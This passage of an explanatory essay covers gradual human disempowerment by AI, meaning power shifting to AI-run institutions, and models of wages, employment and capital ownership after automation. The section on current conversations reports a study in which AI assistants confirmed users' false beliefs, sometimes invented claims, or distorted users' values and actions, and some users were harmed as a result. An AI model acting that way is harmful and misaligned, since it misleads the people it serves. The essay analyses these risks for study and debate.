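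"No incentive" goes too far, because elections, reputation and fear of unrest are incentives too. The comparison is useful mainly because it isolates the economic motive, which lets us consider what remains without it. Drago and Laine's argument overlaps with that of Kulveit and colleagues but is narrower. It mainly concerns powerful people and organisations that stop needing everyone else, whereas Kulveit and colleagues also consider a future in which the powerful lose control too.

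Some differences between AI income and oil income also make the outlook worse. An oil-rich ruler still needs policemen, clerks and doctors, whereas AI could do those jobs as well as provide the income. A government can also tax the oil in its own territory, but AI profits may go to companies abroad. A country without such companies could lose its wage taxes and receive nothing in their place. Its government would then be poor as well as indifferent to its people, which the comparison with rentier states doesn't account for.

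### Does Norway refute the comparison?

Norway exports a lot of oil and gas but is still one of the world's most secure democracies. If oil money made governments indifferent to their citizens, it should have done so there.

*Oil Wealth Dissatisfaction and Political Trust in Norway* (Listhaug, 2005) describes how Norway used state institutions to bring its new oil wealth under political control. The government took a large part in oil production and designed a tax system that guaranteed the state a big share of the income. According to PESD, an energy research programme at Stanford University, a study by Mark Thurber and Benedicte Tangen Istad found that the history of Statoil, the national oil company, was "messy and political". Still, Norwegian institutions were strong enough to restrain the company at a few important moments.

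Norway isn't the only exception. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, note that the United States and Canada became major economic powers partly on resource revenues and remained democratic throughout. Oil arguably even paid for several decades of democracy in Venezuela. They suggest that the political curse may exist only in certain periods, such as after the oil price rises of the 1970s, or only in certain places. On the economic curse, Frankel (2026), in *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse?*, finds that experience in the United States, Australia, Chile and Norway does not support the idea that more oil and gas must crowd out manufacturing. But his evidence is about industry and shows little about whether governments listen to their citizens.

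These cases count against any claim that income from a resource inevitably corrupts a government. They are much weaker evidence about AI, because Norway still depended on its citizens, who went on working, paying income tax, staffing the ministries and serving in the army. The oil money was in addition to what they contributed. Norway therefore shows what a democracy can do with a windfall, but not what happens when the windfall comes from a technology that also takes over its citizens' jobs, including teaching and policing.

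Norway's timing may be the more useful lesson. The country had been a democracy for generations before it found large oil fields at the end of the 1960s, so voters already had working institutions they could use to claim the money. A country that waited until AI companies dominated its economy would have to build such institutions while its largest taxpayers opposed them.

### What happens in conversations with AI now

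There is already some evidence about AI and personal judgement, but it comes from individual conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest for severity on a four-level scale. On a test set, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of human ratings.

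In the study's special sense of the term, a person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. The paper gives the example of someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might wrongly tell her that the forest is degraded scrubland, or push her to rank jobs above nature against her own values. She might also ask it to write her comment to the planning authority, then send the comment even though it misstates her position.

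The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what a user valued, so they mostly measured the potential for such distortion. Severe potential for distortion of reality was the most common kind, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The assistant typically confirmed a belief the user already held, such as that government agents were following him, and less often made something up. Severe potential for distorted value judgements and distorted actions was rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Moderate and severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and less than 1% of those about software.

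In a smaller number of conversations, the researchers found signs of actual harm. About 0.048% showed users adopting a false belief, and some of these users then ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. In 0.018%, users had acted against their values, such as by sending a message the AI had written and regretting it. These figures are probably too low, because people who regret a message don't always come back to tell the chatbot. Even a rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000 conversations a day if there were 100 million in total, which the paper calls a conservative assumption.

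Two further results come from about 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Moderate and severe cases became more frequent between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not say why. The models had changed, but the kind of people who leave ratings, or their willingness to confide in a machine, may have changed too. Users also approved of conversations with potential for distortion more often than average. Approval was above average even where users had apparently adopted a false belief, but well below average where they had acted against their values. This fits Sahoo's point that people may not notice some kinds of influence, at least within a single conversation. It also gives AI companies a commercial reason to be cautious about training on approval, since users can be satisfied with conversations that don't serve them well.

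None of this measures a society's loss of influence. By the study's definition, even a prisoner can be fully empowered if he understands his situation and acts on his own values. Everyone in a nation could meet that definition and still have no say in how it is run. The data consist of separate conversations with one company's product, so the researchers don't know what most users did afterwards. The study also doesn't compare AI with other influences. Friends, horoscopes and newspapers confirm false beliefs too, and an AI assistant might replace something worse. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic and the other two had helped to write *Gradual Disempowerment*, so they were hardly detached, though they published their prompts for others to use.

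Sharma and colleagues suggest how small distortions might spread to institutions. Before AI systems compete with people directly, teams of people and AI will compete with people working alone. If these teams work faster but their output fits their human members' values less well, important work could drift away from what anyone wants. British members of parliament already appear to use AI to help write speeches. Someone would need to find out whether those speeches express views the speakers would not otherwise have held, which the study doesn't examine.

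### Would people let it happen?

The school example assumed that parents objected only after ten years. Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks people would fight much earlier. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, he argues that gradual scenarios describe technology in detail and society hardly at all. In his view, these scenarios include feedback that makes things worse but none that slows the process, and the public in them watches its own decline without serious opposition.

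Workers have resisted new technology before. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811–12, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America went on strike with limits on AI among its demands. Many of the people whose jobs AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than weavers were. Jedlička imagines politics splitting between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the technology, and radicals who have lost theirs to it. He also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union, China and the United States have very different laws and welfare systems.

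Jedlička's most original idea is the "social singularity", a sudden change in society that happens before advanced AI arrives, because people expect it. He thinks this expectation could defeat itself, unlike a bank run, in which depositors who expect a bank to fail make it fail by withdrawing their money. If enough people expect to lose control, they may vote, strike or riot in ways that prevent it.

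Kulveit and colleagues partly answer much of this. They consider the idea that healthy institutions would restrain unhealthy ones, and reply by pointing to the shifting of burdens. They argue that states that hold back could lose ground to those that don't. They also think AI could let a government predict unrest and stop it early. But these claims concern a late stage, when AI already runs the police and the economy. Jedlička is right that they say little about the years before that, when most of the resistance would presumably take place.

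That makes the order of events crucial. Screenwriters could bargain over AI in 2023 because studios still needed them. The teachers' union in the school example could win strong protections in the first year and almost none in the tenth. Early conflict might therefore stop the drift, but the weavers and farm labourers also fought early, and Jedlička admits that their direct effect was often short-lived. He also concedes that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any upheaval. He gives good reasons to doubt a smooth decline but does not claim to predict what would happen instead.

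### Could honest AI advisers prevent it?

Another objection is that people could ask AI systems where things are heading, if those systems are aligned in the sense that they do what their users want. An honest AI adviser would warn a government if a proposed reform would leave its citizens powerless, and the government could choose a different one. 80,000 Hours lists this among the reasons the problem might solve itself.

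David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, replied in the discussion under *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a blog post about it, that even fully aligned personal representatives "won't necessarily be able to solve important collective action problems". In a collective action problem, each person does better by making a choice that leaves everyone worse off if they all make it. Suppose every parent has an honest AI adviser, which tells them that an AI tutor will raise their daughter's marks, but that if all parents choose tutors, the country will lose its teachers and much of its control over education. One family's decision hardly affects whether the country loses them, so a well-informed parent may still choose the tutor. Duvenaud told Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that he expects ordinary competition to lead to a race to the bottom even with perfectly aligned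 personal AI. He also doubts that governments would let citizens have AI powerful enough to organise an effective protest.

It also matters whose instructions the AI systems follow. Companies and ministries run most of the powerful ones, and a system that faithfully serves a tutoring company will help it sell tutoring. People also often ignore good advice. A minister whose AI adviser tells her that her policy is dangerous may go ahead anyway because her party wants it.

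A weaker version of the objection still holds, because collective action problems have solutions, and people already use some of them, such as binding contracts, unions and treaties. AI advisers that could negotiate on behalf of millions of parents at once might make such agreements much easier to reach, and Kulveit and colleagues themselves include AI delegates among their possible remedies. If the advisers could also commit their users to an agreement, each parent could promise to keep a human teacher if the others did too. Advisers that could only give advice would mostly help people understand their loss of influence, without helping them prevent it.

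Wiblin finds it hard to see how humanity as a whole would become poorer if people own all the AI systems, since the profits would go to people. They would, but that doesn't settle which people own the systems. A reader who commented on the LessWrong post by Kulveit and colleagues accepts that society's responsiveness depends on human work, but expects the process to concentrate power in a few humans, or in misaligned AI systems, before it reaches complete disempowerment. For people outside the few, this would differ little in practice from complete disempowerment.

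### Would a peaceful handover be a loss?

People might gradually lose influence without resisting, yet live comfortably under institutions that AI systems run. Kulveit and colleagues would count this as an enormous loss, even if the quality of life never fell below today's, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards the ends it chooses. However, 80,000 Hours mentions the view that such a future could be good, or nearly as good as the alternatives. Benevolent AI systems might manage society expertly while people flourish, or humanity might one day be happy to leave the future to AI systems it regards as worthy descendants.

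Part of this disagreement is about what people are entitled to want. Someone who mainly wants food, safety and pleasant company may find little to object to in a well-run society that she can't influence, while someone who values self-government for its own sake will object however pleasant the society is. No fact about AI will settle this, but the first person is taking a larger risk than she may realise, because she will have no way to complain if someone else takes charge.

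How good such a future would be also depends on what the AI systems are like. If they have experiences and live good lives, a future that belongs mostly to them could contain a great deal of happiness, and people who give no special weight to their own species might welcome it. If they have no experiences, nobody would enjoy most of what they produced. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called such a civilisation "a Disneyland with no children". 80,000 Hours lists this and fierce competition among digital agents as two ways a handover could destroy most of the future's value. Nobody yet knows how to tell whether an AI system has experiences, which is a reason to postpone any handover that people could not undo.

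Whether people choose to hand over control also matters, even if AI successors would use it equally well either way. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* is closer to a voluntary handover, since governments in that scenario choose to transfer authority after years of work on safety. In the gradual process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, nobody makes that decision. People who would welcome AI successors therefore have a reason to oppose the gradual process, because it gives them no say in which successors they get.

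## What would happen to jobs and wages?

If a teacher loses her job to software, the pay in any new job she finds depends on which tasks machines still can't do and how cheaply they do the rest. Two economic models describe this in detail. In both, an hour of work earns what it adds to output, as it would in a competitive market. Neither model covers who receives the income from capital, which matters more as wages shrink relative to the economy.

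### Why automation first raises wages and then lowers them

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) divide all work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, which they suggest measuring by how much computation a machine needs to do each task. Adding up a column of figures is near the bottom. Walking over uneven ground is much higher, although people find it easy. Machines and people can both do the tasks below a certain threshold, but only people can do those above it. The threshold rises as technology improves.

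Because the tasks are so small, Korinek and Suh can answer the old objection that technology always creates new jobs. They argue that new jobs only recombine old tasks. A "prompt engineer", who writes instructions for AI systems, decides what she wants, writes a request, reads the result and considers whether to try again. People did all of this long before AI. A new job therefore gives people work only if some of its tasks are still above the threshold.

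The tasks are complements, so doing more of one can't make up for neglecting another. A restaurant with superb cooks and nobody to wash up soon runs out of plates. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, which is below 1 for complements. With the value of 0.5 that Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, output is

Y = A ÷ [Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L]

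where K is capital, L is labour, Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do, and A is general productivity. The formula applies as long as workers are scarcer than machines in a sense that an example makes clear.

In an economy with one unit of labour, four units of capital and A equal to 1, the wage is 1 when machines can't do any task. As machines take over some tasks, people concentrate on the others, output rises, and the wage climbs to about 2.6 when machines can do a little over half of all tasks. Beyond that point, the gain from higher output is outweighed by crowding. The same workforce is squeezed into fewer and fewer tasks, so an extra worker adds less and the wage falls. When machines can do 80% of tasks, the wage is back to 1, even though output is five times what it was at the start. Four units of capital are then spread over 80% of the tasks and one unit of labour over the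 other 20%, which is the same amount per task. A worker is therefore no scarcer than a machine and earns the same, and further automation makes no difference.

More capital postpones the fall in wages. With nine units of capital instead of four, the wage at 80% automation would be 3.24, and it would not fall back to 1 until machines could do 90% of tasks. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and capital accumulation. Past a certain point automation lowers wages, but investment raises them again, because adding machines makes the tasks that only people can do more valuable.

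### Do the difficult tasks ever run out?

Investment can stay ahead of automation only if some tasks always remain for people. Korinek and Suh consider both possibilities. If there is no limit to how complex tasks can be, the human share of tasks may shrink by a steady percentage every year without ever reaching zero. Wages then rise forever, provided the share shrinks more slowly than capital can grow in the long run, which is 18% a year with the values in their simulations. With those values, wages grow fastest when the human share shrinks by 9% a year.

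But the human brain is finite, so there may be a limit to how complex a task any person can do. Once machines reach that limit, wages collapse regardless of how much people save, because an extra worker is then worth no more than an extra machine, and machines can be built in any number.

The simulations include one future in which tasks never run out, two in which they do, and one mixture.

| Scenario | What machines can do | Wages |
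|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Another 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Rise for ever, at close to the economy's growth of about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Every task after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks within a few years, with a long tail that stays human | Collapse early, then begin to recover around year 9 |

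The periods of 20 and 5 years are inputs, taken from a guess that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made in May 2023. In the "collapse", the simulations' starting values imply that wages fall by nearly two-thirds, not to zero. Wages then stay at that level while the economy grows by 18% a year, doubling about every four years, so labour's share of income falls towards zero.

Other assumptions can make the outlook better or worse. If a tenth of all income goes to the owners of resources in fixed supply, such as minerals, wages peak after about 10 years even in the business-as-usual scenario. They fall to the level of a machine's earnings after 25 years, because the scarcity of these resources holds back investment. If machines also take over research, general productivity rises quickly and raises wages, even after they have collapsed. Korinek and Suh find this plausible, but expect fixed resources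 to limit the gains eventually.

In a version of the model where some people can do more complex tasks than others, those who can still do tasks that machines can't earn more and more, but their number shrinks. Everyone else earns only what it would cost to have a machine do the same work. The people with the most training lose the most when machines can do their work, so a surgeon's wage would fall further than a hospital porter's.

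A government could hold back automation to protect wages. In the baseline AGI scenario, a government that wanted the fastest possible wage growth would start doing this in year 14, and wages would then keep rising. The country would lose little output at first, but it would eventually give up almost all of the output it could have had. That would make the policy hard to sustain if other countries didn't follow it.

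### What it costs to replace a person

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, starts from the assumption that AGI exists and can do any kind of work if it has enough compute. He also assumes that the amount of compute keeps growing without limit. A person's wage then has a ceiling:

wage ≤ price of compute × compute needed to do the same work

Suppose a bookkeeper can close a shop's accounts in an hour, and the compute to do the same job costs $0.50. No employer will pay her more than $0.50 for that hour, however long she trained and however much the shop depends on its accounts. At that rate, she would earn at most $1,000 for 2,000 hours of work a year. If the compute cost $80, she could earn up to $80 an hour. For physical work, the compute bill also includes the energy the machines use. For the same reason, wages in Robin Hanson's economy of brain copies fall to roughly the cost of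 hardware and energy.

Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. Growing food, producing energy and doing science are probably bottlenecks. Hospitality, design and the arts are probably supplementary, and he suspects that academic economics is too. Machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, alone or alongside people who earn exactly the wage ceiling. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human, and a waiter, for example, might keep his job for life. But this work pays less than the ceiling, because otherwise employers would automate it.

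Since the ceiling doesn't rise with output, labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that the economy's computers could one day perform 10⁵⁴. Even at 10¹⁸ each, ten billion people would add only one part in 10²⁶ to that total. The 10⁵⁴ figure is highly speculative, but the fall in labour's share requires only that compute keeps growing and the human population doesn't keep up.

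His model also has a more cheerful result, that total wages can't fall below their level before AGI. The reasoning is that workers could move to a zone without AGI and carry on as before. If they would produce more there than they earn outside, the economy could gain by moving them, so a competitive market would already have done it. The result applies to workers as a group, and some could still lose a lot. It also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. If workers in the zone need land, they have to outbid the AGI economy for it.

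This result is closer to the collapse in Korinek and Suh's simulations than it seems. In their example with four units of capital, the wage after full automation was 1, the same as when machines did nothing. Restrepo's comparison economy also produces everything with human labour. Today's wages are much higher than in such an economy because people already work with lorries, power stations and computers. Under both models, workers could lose most of this advantage.

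The transition's effect on workers also depends on what limits automation. If compute is scarce, firms automate slowly and workers have time to move to other tasks. If compute is plentiful and only a better algorithm is missing, the wage for a skill can drop suddenly when a program can do the last task that required it. Restrepo, who has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025, considers helping workers share these risks a central policy problem.

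### Does comparative advantage guarantee paid work?

Many economists think David Ricardo's theory of trade answers the fear that machines will leave people with nothing to do. Ricardo explained in the early nineteenth century why a country can gain from trade even if its neighbour makes everything more efficiently. The neighbour can't make everything at once, so it does best to concentrate on what it is especially good at and buy the rest. By the same reasoning, even a superintelligence would want to trade with people. Benzell and Fradkin discuss this in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, using the example of humans and ants. Ants are small and weak, but a human with better things to do might still find it useful to trade with them.

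Suppose a server can do $100 worth of engineering in an hour, or write 50 letters. A person can write 10 letters an hour and can't do engineering. If there is only one server, every letter it writes costs its owner $2 in lost engineering. The owner would therefore pay a person up to $2 a letter, or $20 an hour, even though the server writes five times as fast.

Suppose that anyone can rent another server for $2.50 an hour. Letters cost 5 cents each, so the person can earn at most $0.50 an hour. She still has a comparative advantage in letters, but it is worth very little, because the owner no longer has to give up any engineering to get them written. By Ricardo's argument, people can count on a good wage only while machines are scarce.

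Restrepo also argues that if people did some of the necessary work and machines did the rest, the machines' output would grow every year while the human output would not. The economy would soon have too much of what machines produce and too little of what people produce, so it would be profitable to use machines for the human tasks as well. He adds that Ricardo's original example of trade between two countries implies only that at least one of them specialises. A very large country can make both goods and set the price at which the small one sells.

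People would still be able to earn something, because work that saves compute has a price above zero as long as that compute has other uses. But nothing guarantees that this price will cover rent and food. Horses could still pull carts after the invention of the lorry, but their work no longer earned enough to cover their feed and stabling. A legal minimum wage doesn't solve the problem. If a person's work is worth $0.50 an hour and the law requires $10, employers won't hire her.

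Fifty cents might buy a lot if AI made necessities extremely cheap, so a low money wage doesn't necessarily mean poverty. But machines competing for land and energy could keep food and housing expensive. Whether a person could live on her wage therefore depends on how fast the cost of replacing an hour of her work falls compared with the cost of what she needs to live. The models don't show which would fall faster.

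The best argument for optimism is probably historical. Ricardo came to fear that machinery would put workers out of a job, and most of the jobs he knew did disappear. Yet in 2026 the share of Americans of prime working age who have a job is close to its highest since 2000. Machines made goods cheap, and people spent the savings on other things, mostly services that other people provided. But over those two centuries, every automated industry still needed people somewhere in its supply chain. The historical record is less reassuring if machines can also provide the new services.

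### Work that people want from people

A robot can't replace a worker if customers are paying for a person to do the work. Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, calls this kind of work the relational sector. He and his colleagues ran an experiment in which people stated how much they would pay for an art print, with real money at stake. People would pay much more for a unique print if a person had made it than if AI had. When the researchers said there were 500 copies, people would pay far less for the human print but the same amount for the AI print. Imas thinks buyers wanted a connection with the artist, and that hundreds of copies weaken it.

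Many ordinary jobs could become part of what Imas calls the relational sector, so he doesn't expect everybody to become an artist or a ballerina. Doctors, for example, now spend much of their time on insurance forms and telephone calls. If machines did all of that, patients might still pay extra for a human to explain the diagnosis and comfort them, which would count as relational work by Imas's definition.

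Restrepo doubts that people would insist on a human therapist if an AI one knew them perfectly, never tired and was available at any hour. He also doubts that parents would keep a sick child away from a superhuman diagnostic system because it lacked the human touch. In his model, enough compute can make up for whatever the machine lacks. But this assumes that people care only about the result. Someone who wants her brother to give the speech at her wedding doesn't want a better speech from a machine, and no amount of compute changes that, so the ceiling on wages doesn't apply to work like this.

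Social rules could have a similar effect. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that a society keeps for humans even though machines could do it, such as that of priests, judges and lawmakers. If there are enough of these jobs, wages can keep growing after full automation becomes possible. But they add that such jobs might disappear, because people may find it hard to defend human judges if AI judges are clearly fairer, and robots may become so lifelike that customers can't tell them from humans.

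How much this work could pay depends on what share of their income people spend on it. Suppose that labour now receives 60% of an economy's income of 100, and that full automation makes the economy ten times as large. If people then spend 10% of their income on services provided by people, and all of it goes to the workers, total wages rise from 60 to 100, even though labour's share of income falls from 60% to 10%. If they spend only 1%, total wages fall to 10.

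Phil Trammell, the head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, expects the share to be small because AI will presumably invent many new things for people to buy. He draws an analogy with a Mongolian long ago, who might have expected richer descendants to have enough yoghurt, yurts and horses and to spend the rest of their money on singers. People have since invented countless other things to buy, and the share that goes to singers is still negligible. Trammell accepts that the share could be large or small, and Imas admits that nobody has collected the data needed to decide, such as how much extra people would pay for a human in each occupation. Imas's print experiment supports the idea that the preference exists, but it involved one small purchase and can't show how people would spend a much larger income.

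### Young workers since ChatGPT

Payroll records give the most detailed picture of what has happened so far. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at American firms that used the payroll company ADP from January 2021 to June 2026. It ranked occupations by how susceptible their tasks are to AI and divided them into five groups.

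They found no widespread loss of jobs. From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment rose by about 6% in the whole sample and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. The exposed occupations therefore had 19% fewer young workers than if they had grown as fast as the rest. In July 2025 that gap was 15%. Employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the exposed occupations rose by about 10%.

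Firms mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and base pay changed little. A possible reason may be found in how people use Anthropic's Claude. Usage records show that employment of young workers declined in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to the system, with no such pattern where they mostly use it to help with their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is good at textbook knowledge, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, but less good at what people learn through years of practice.

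The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* (2026) updates some of these figures every month. In its release of 21 October 2026, the employment trend for home health aides is very different from that for programmers. AI can do little of the aides' physical and personal work, and employment has grown more among aides aged 22 to 25 than among older ones. This is consistent with demand for human care holding up, but an ageing population would also explain growing demand for aides.

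A simulation suggests why laws against dismissal might not help newcomers. In *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026), AI workers that cost 70% of a human wage apply for the same vacancies as people. They raise unemployment by 4.1 percentage points and reduce human employment by about 12 people per run. When firms can't dismiss anyone, human employment still falls by 5 because AI workers fill some of the vacancies. About 94% of those who are dismissed find work again at some point. The simulation only partly matches the payroll data, because dismissals cause most of its fall in human employment, whereas American firms have so far mostly hired less.

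### Is AI the cause?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the decline, and several economists doubt that it did. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) quotes David Deming of Harvard, who says junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release and suspects that remote work is the cause. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York also found that companies had become less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that people can do from home, and that AI didn't explain the rise in recent graduates' unemployment.

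The payroll data allow a rough test of this. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for how much of an occupation's work is done from home reduces the gap only to 15 points, so remote work doesn't seem to be the main explanation. Adjusting for the share of workers with a degree halves it to 9. With both adjustments and one for interest rates, the gap is 8 points and is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Education might therefore be the real cause, for example if firms had hired too many graduates, but the same result could also appear if AI replaces what workers learn in formal education.

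Timing is another difficulty. Only 3.7% of firms reported using AI in the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey in September 2023, according to Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment*. Graduates' prospects had already been getting worse relative to other workers for years. Employ America concludes that AI can't have caused the early part of the decline, which seems right. But the survey may miss employees who use AI without their employer's involvement. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite surveys of American workers that put use at nearly 50% by 2025. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also point out that exposed occupations had returned to about their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, so the fall since then isn't just the end of a pandemic boom. Iscenko and Millet (2026), who examined the 2025 version of the Brynjolfsson study, still consider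 its diagnosis flawed.

Figures for graduates as a whole are also hard to interpret. Unemployment among young graduates has risen over the past three years. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, points out that many of the junior jobs they used to get involve routine research, analysis and writing, which AI can now largely do. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment also rose among young people without degrees, who are less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI, and takes this as a sign that AI isn't the main cause. That inference is reasonable for the overall rise, but it's a weaker objection to the payroll study, which found a similar gap in occupations that don't require a degree.

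*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), which uses a national household survey, finds that the decline in employment in AI-exposed occupations was among young workers without a degree. The number of graduates in these occupations rose, but so did the unemployment rate of graduates who had last worked in one, by 0.55 percentage points. More graduates were therefore moving both into and out of these occupations.

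Evidence from other places is just as mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no clear link between AI and total employment. It also cites a study of an online freelance marketplace, where writing jobs fell by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release. Elsewhere, demand for freelance machine learning programmers grew by 24%. In Britain, firms with high exposure to AI have slowed hiring, especially of junior staff.

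### Why the data fit every scenario

None of this can show which long-run model is right. In Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, wages rise at first, so a healthy labour market in 2026 could still be followed by a wage collapse in the 2040s. A sharp fall in wages wouldn't prove that a permanent collapse had begun, because in their "bout of automation" scenario wages fall and then recover. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026), which uses government data up to October 2026, addresses why job losses show up before job creation. If losses do come first, early figures will look worse than the eventual result.

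The payroll study also measures something different from what the models predict. It compares young workers in exposed jobs with young workers in other jobs, so if AI reduced employment equally in both groups, the study would show no gap. The models predict wages for workers in general and assume that everyone who wants work finds it at some wage. So far, firms have changed how many people they hire and mostly left base pay alone, which neither model allows for.

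A few other figures would be more informative. One is labour's share of national income, which falls towards zero in both models if machines learn to do everything. Another is the full cost of having AI do an hour's work in a common job to the same standard, including the time people spend checking it. If that cost fell below the wage in one occupation after another and employers still hired people at the old pay, either Restrepo's ceiling would be wrong or customers would be paying extra to have a person do the work. Whether the tasks that machines can't yet do form a long tail or a short list matters most in Korinek and Suh's model, but it is also the hardest thing to measure.

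## Who would own the wealth?

If labour's share of income falls towards zero, nearly all income will go to the owners of capital. If courts and governments also keep enforcing property rights, which is far from certain, a person's share of the economy would depend on how much capital she owned when wages became negligible and how fast it grew afterwards.

Rudolf Laine, who later co-wrote *The Intelligence Curse*, set out this view in *Capital, AGI, and Human Ambition*, an essay he published in December 2024 under the name L Rudolf L. He thinks money will matter more than ever after AGI, because it will reliably buy talent, which it can't do now. The essay responds to people who say that money won't matter then.

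An investor who wants to start a rocket company can easily buy steel and land, but hiring the best engineers is harder. He may not recognise them, and they may prefer other work whatever he pays. Laine's example is Blue Origin, the rocket company of Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, which started two years before SpaceX and fell far behind it. With AI that can replace labour, anyone who can pay for the compute can run a thousand copies of the same brilliant engineer.

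People without money would lose their main way to move up. A founder with a good idea and no savings can get a large stake in a company today because investors need her to run it. A venture capital fund that could run hundreds of AI-led start-ups by itself would have no reason to give her one. Laine expects careers in science to close in much the same way. Politics might change least, because voters probably want a human to do the job. In his best case, society resembles a much richer and more unequal Norway, where everyone lives well but children stay close to their parents' social position. He doesn't expect governments to even out the starting positions, and cites *The Great Leveler*, a history concluding that all large reductions in inequality came from total war, revolution, state collapse or pandemics.

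Scott Alexander restates the argument in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* and adds that if everyone has about equally good AI investment advisers, everyone will earn about the same return, so all fortunes will grow in proportion. A woman with ten times her neighbour's wealth would still have ten times as much a century later if both saved the same share of their income.

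### Why saving by the rich has helped workers

In their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that inequality might keep growing instead of freezing. They start from the French economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in 2013 that the rich save more of their income and earn higher returns than the poor, so their share of wealth rises until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts the process. Trammell and Patel think Piketty's account will probably hold in the future, although he was probably wrong to apply it to the past.

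In the past, capital and labour were complements. A carpenter gets little use from a third hammer. If all factory owners save and build more factories, they compete for the same workers, which raises wages and lowers the return on each factory. If the return falls far enough, owners as a group can even earn less in total than they did with fewer factories.

Korinek and Suh's formula illustrates the size of this effect. Suppose machines can do half of all tasks and there is one unit of labour. If owners save enough to raise the capital stock from 4 units to 9, total wages rise from 2.56 to 3.24, while total capital income falls from 0.64 to 0.36, or from 20% of all income to 10%.

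After full automation, an extra machine no longer needs a worker, so it adds as much output as the one before it. In the same model, the wage stays at 1 while capital's share of income rises from 80% with 4 units of capital to 90% with 9 and 99% with 99. Saving by the rich no longer helps anyone else, except through what they give away or pay in tax.

Trammell and Patel have strong evidence for their account of the past. Capital's share of income in developed countries has mostly stayed between 20% and 40%, which would be an odd coincidence if machines had been able to replace workers freely. They also cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. Piketty's main contrary evidence is that capital became scarcer in Britain and France in the middle of the twentieth century but did not earn a larger share of income.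 Heavy regulation of capital at the time could explain that.

Their account of the future assumes full automation. They later clarified that this requires only that machines offer a close enough substitute for everything people buy, and that capital be plentiful. Some human jobs could remain, and wages could even be very high in absolute terms. The blogger Zvi complains in *Dos Capital* that people in such debates often leave key assumptions unstated. An important one here is that humans would still own the capital.

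### Who owns capital now

If labour's share of income fell to zero, income would still be perfectly equal if everyone held the same number of shares in every company. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, therefore separates the claim that labour's share will vanish from the claim that only a global tax on capital could then prevent extreme inequality. Getting from the first claim to the second depends on how ownership is distributed now.

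Economists often measure inequality by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one person has everything. If some fraction of the population shared everything equally and the rest had nothing, the coefficient would be 1 minus that fraction. The right-hand column of the table uses this to make Trammell and Patel's figures easier to picture.

| Measure | Gini coefficient | Same value if all of it belonged in equal parts to |
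|---|---|---|
| US income before redistribution | 0.42 | 58% of people |
| Income in South Africa in 2014, the highest on record for a country | 0.63 | 37% of people |
| US wealth | 0.75 | 25% of people |
| US holdings of publicly traded shares | Over 0.9 | Fewer than 10% of people |
| Income after full automation, as an illustration | 0.95 | 5% of people |

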